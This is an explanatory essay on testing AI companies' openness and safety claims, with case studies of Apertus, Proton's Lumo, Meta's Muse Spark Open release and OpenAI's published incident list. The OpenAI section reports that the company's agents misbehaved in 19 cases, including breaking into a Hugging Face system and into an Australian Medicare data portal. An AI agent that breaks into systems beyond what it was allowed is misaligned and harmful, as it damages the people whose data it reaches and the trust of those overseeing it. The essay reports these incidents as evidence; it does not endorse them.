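Courts can take years to decide whether a company misled anyone, and many misleading claims break no law. A customer choosing a model, or a journalist with a deadline, has to judge a claim much sooner and mostly from public documents. Eight steps will settle many claims in an afternoon:

1. Write down the exact claim, with its date and the product and version it covers.
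2. Name the standard it invokes, such as the Open Source Initiative's definition or the company's own safety framework. If the claim is too vague to be wrong, there is nothing to test.
3. List the evidence that would have to exist if the claim were true.
4. Look for that evidence in the licence, the code repository, the system card or the framework.
5. Ask who checked the claim and what they could see, since an audit with access to internal records can establish more than a rating of public documents.
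6. Ask what the claim cost the company.
7. Compare the claim with earlier versions of it and with what the company did later.
8. Judge the claim supported, unsupported, misleading or false.

A reader can test a claim better by listing the evidence it would need before looking for any. A company's announcement tends to link to the evidence the company has, so a reader who starts there may be reassured by a long technical report without noticing that it doesn't address the claim.

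Suppose a developer writes, "We tested this model for its usefulness to bioterrorists before release." The four verdicts would apply like this:

- **Supported:** the system card describes the tests and their results, and the dates fit.
- **Unsupported:** the system card doesn't mention any such tests, although the developer may have run them.
- **Misleading:** the tests consisted of a ten-question quiz.
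- **False:** the developer's records show that it ran the tests a month after the release.

Even a false claim is washing only if the company kept it after it should have known better.

### Why the cost of a claim matters

Outsiders can't directly check many safety claims, especially those about a company's priorities. But they can ask whether an insincere company would have made the same claim.

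Suppose half of all AI companies are sincere about safety, and that 95 per cent of the sincere ones and 90 per cent of the others say they take it seriously. Hearing a company say so should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that it is sincere from 50 per cent to only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. The statement is weak evidence because an insincere company can make it just as easily.

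Suppose that half of companies are sincere, and that 60 per cent of sincere companies publish their embarrassing failures but only 10 per cent of insincere ones do. A company that publishes them then has a 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent, chance of being sincere. For a company that doesn't, the chance is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or 31 per cent, so not publishing is evidence of insincerity but not proof.

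Economists call an informative action of this kind a costly signal. It has to be harder or riskier for an insincere company than for a sincere one, so expense alone isn't enough. Chevron spent many millions on its butterfly advertisements, but an oil company can buy advertisements whether or not it cares about butterflies. The economist Michael Spence made the same argument about education in 1973: a degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, provided that able students find it easier to get. Similarly, a company that lets outsiders publish whatever they find in its records risks little if it has behaved well and a great deal if it hasn't.

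When a developer makes sacrifices to back a claim, that is evidence of its sincerity, but the claim may still be wrong. A team may sacrifice a lot for a safety method that doesn't work. The size of the sacrifice hardly matters when a reader can check the claim directly. For example, a developer can attach an Apache licence to a model in a minute, but the licence still gives users the rights it describes.

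### Apertus and Lumo

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. CSCS (2026) called Apertus "fully open" when it announced version 1.5 in July, and said the project is transparent about its training data, code and development. Proton advertises the code of its assistant Lumo as "fully open source" and says anyone can therefore verify that Lumo is private and secure.

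The European Open Source AI Index assessed the first version of Apertus around the start of September 2025, at about the same time as it compiled the evidence in its *Lumo AI* entry.

| | Apertus | Lumo |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Released and documented | Not disclosed |
| Weights | Released, from many stages of training | Not shared |
| Training code | In several public repositories | None |
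| Model card | A broad overview, with links to details | None |
| Datasheets | Provide the necessary information | None |
| Preprint or peer-reviewed paper | None yet | None |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Unclear |

This evidence supports the claim for the first version of Apertus. The missing papers don't undermine it, because the Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't require papers. Version 1.5 needs its own check because it also handles images and audio, which presumably required new training data. In August 2026 the index still listed the 2025 version.

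Apertus gave up some performance to be open. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built on Apertus, says that a truly open source model probably can't use some data and performs worse as a result. A developer that only wanted the label would have little reason to accept this. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, attributes a slight quality gap to the model's reliance on public data that respects copyright. His colleague Federico Magnolfi estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch, but less money and computing power probably account for much of that difference. A publicly funded project also gives up less by being open than a company that sells its model would, so Apertus's sacrifice is weaker evidence of sincerity than the same sacrifice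 would be from Meta.

Lumo is harder to judge because, as Proton told the index, it is a service that uses other developers' models. It seems unfair to mark Proton down for not releasing training data that belongs to Mistral, but Proton could release its own service's code. *Lumo*, a review by the website is it really FOSS?, last updated in April 2026, found that the phone and web apps had an open source licence but found no code for the service itself, including the part that communicates with the models.

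The claim that Lumo is "fully open source" is therefore false. Proton used more careful wording when it released the code of the mobile apps, calling Lumo "an open source application". That is true if "application" means the program on a customer's phone, but many customers will take it to mean the whole assistant. Proton's *Lumo privacy* page also describes all the models behind Lumo as open source. They include Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, but Swissinfo uses the Qwen family as an example of models that are merely open-weight.

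Proton's claim that anyone can verify Lumo's privacy is unsupported. The apps' public code can show how an app encrypts a conversation before storing it. But Proton's servers have to decrypt each question so that a model can answer it, and the public code doesn't show whether Proton honors its promise to keep no logs on those servers. Even if Proton published the server code, customers couldn't be sure that its servers were running it. An outside audit could provide better evidence.

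In *Proton markets Lumo as "open source"*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, a customer reports asking Proton for the code and not getting it. The customer says Proton's support staff replied that the open-source claim reflected "our long-term intention", not necessarily the state of the product at launch. Almost three weeks later, the claim was still on the website. Proton has since made real improvements: it has released the apps' code, published a description of Lumo's security and listed the models it uses. But even if the customer misquoted the support staff, Proton was openness washing, because it was still advertising "fully open source" in April 2026, months after the index had publicly challenged the claim.

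The index made a mistake too. On 29 August 2025, Dingemanse wrote that readers had to guess which models Lumo used. But *Proton Announced 'Lumo' as a Privacy-First Chatbot* (Smith, 2025) had named several of them a month earlier, and Notebookcheck had named four and quoted a Proton spokesperson on how Lumo chooses between them. Dingemanse acknowledged Proton's list of models after the company replied, yet in August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index still gave Lumo's base model as "Undisclosed". By then Proton's list had changed, and it now includes Apertus 1.5. Lumo, which the index ranks last, may therefore answer with a newer version of the system the index ranks second.

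### Meta's thresholds and OpenAI's incidents

When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it said it had evaluated the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

To test this statement, a reader first has to find the right framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) introduced the company's updated rules as the "Advanced AI Scaling Framework". Meta may have changed only the name, or it may also have changed the thresholds.

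Under version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk assign a model's risk level and decide whether to approve its release. Outside experts may contribute "where appropriate". A statement that a model "met the thresholds" therefore means that Meta's officers judged it acceptable under the company's own rules. They may have judged correctly, but any company that writes its own rules can make the same statement. Making it does carry some legal risk, because a false statement about following a safety framework can be unlawful in California.

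Meta's earlier report on a closed version of the model, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), suggests what evidence to look for. It rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and couldn't rule out the same level for hacking. Meta lowered both risks to "moderate or lower" with safeguards designed for its API, which included refusing dangerous requests and monitoring use over time for suspicious patterns.

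Those safeguards don't protect a copy that someone runs on their own computer. The July finding of "moderate or lower" therefore doesn't carry over to Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as a later version of the same model. A reader should look for the following evidence in the model card and the full report:

- the risk level Meta assigned to the open model before safeguards;
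- test results for versions whose refusals someone had tried to remove;
- an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable without monitoring by Meta.

Readers can reasonably expect all three. Meta's framework promises a report for each major release and a timely update when a closed model becomes open. For the July report, Meta also tested a version that had never been trained to refuse requests, so it knows how to measure what a model can do without refusals. Meta may have a good case for the release. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 59 on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, well below the 82 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A comparison between Muse Spark Open and models that anyone can already download would be an even better argument.

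Meta's announcement contains none of this evidence, so the announcement alone does not support Meta's statement. The model card or the full report could change that assessment. Meta could have avoided the problem by publishing the full report on the day it released the weights, when readers most needed it.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. A company that only wanted to look safe would have a strong reason to keep such cases quiet, since regulators, rivals and lawyers could use them against it. This makes the cases believable, and publishing them is better evidence of sincerity than any general statement about taking safety seriously.

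OpenAI probably gave up less by making some of these disclosures than it seems. Hugging Face already knew about the break-in there, for example, and developers have to report critical safety incidents to California. The most informative disclosures are those that OpenAI did not have to make and that outsiders would not have discovered.

The Australian case shows why a reader should also look at a company's conduct. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, and that OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

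How much the delay counts against OpenAI's openness depends on when it learned of the breach. If it knew in June, it left an affected government uninformed for about three months, and its later openness deserves less credit. If it discovered the breach only in September, it was honest, but its monitoring missed it for most of the summer. Either way, the delay is evidence against any claim that OpenAI both monitors its agents closely and reports their misbehaviour promptly.

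So the evidence supports OpenAI's admission that its agents misbehaved, but it would not support a claim that the company disclosed this promptly. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the list of 19 cases is complete. The list also doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than Meta's, because a company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will have a longer list.

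### X-Risk Sheets

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed that authors do part of this work themselves. Their X-Risk Sheets are a questionnaire for authors who say their research reduces existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Authors have to explain how the work is supposed to reduce the risk, and whether it improves safety more than it improves AI's general abilities. For a new safety benchmark, the correlation between its scores and models' general ability would help answer the second question.

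One critic expected such forms to produce more safety washing, because if everyone had to fill one in, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something. The critic cited a paper on using AI to forecast events, whose sheet included the argument that better forecasts could help political leaders make wiser decisions in a turbulent world. At this level of abstraction, the critic said, almost any AI paper could claim to reduce the risk. The critic had spent about two years building a forecasting platform and had given up because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment.

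A colleague of Hendrycks defended the form partly because authors might prefer to skip some of its standard questions. They also suggested requiring the form only from people who claim to work on safety or want safety funding, which would remove most of the pressure on everyone else.

An insincere author can fill in a sheet almost as easily as a sincere one, so a completed sheet is poor evidence of sincerity. But it gives a reader the exact claim and some idea of what evidence to look for, which are often the hardest things to get. A funder who asks applicants what result would show that they were wrong, and checks a year later, will make insincere answers riskier.

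### Trusting too easily and punishing too quickly

A reader can make two mistakes with these claims, and the first is to trust a hollow one. A customer may send private documents to a service that is less secure than it seems, or a legislator may exempt a model from a rule because of its label. Misplaced trust also hurts honest competitors. If customers believe Lumo is as open as Apertus, the Apertus team gets no advantage from having given up useful data.

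A reader can also make the mistake of punishing an honest claim because it is incomplete. A hospital that publishes its model's weights and code but keeps its patients' scans private may decide, after being accused of openness washing, to publish nothing next time. The public would then lose the weights and code as well, and other hospitals would learn not to disclose theirs.

How sure a reader should be before trusting a claim depends on the harm from trusting an unsound claim (*H*) and the loss from rejecting a sound one (*R*). If the chance that the claim is sound is *p*, trusting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*, and rejecting it has an expected loss of *p* × *R*. Trusting is the better choice when *p* is greater than *H* ÷ (*H* + *R*).

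How sure a reader needs to be before trusting a claim depends on how much harm a false claim would do compared with rejecting a true one. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI agent with access to its patient records, and a false safety claim would do nine times as much harm as passing up a good product. The hospital should trust the claim only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. For someone who wants help with recipes, a false claim might do only a quarter as much harm as rejecting a true one, so being more than 20 per cent sure would be enough.

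People who publish verdicts also affect what companies disclose. If legislators treat OpenAI's 19 cases as proof that it is less safe than a company that has published none, other companies will have a good reason to publish none. Legislators can still criticise OpenAI for the break-in and for telling Australia so late, while giving it credit for publishing the cases.
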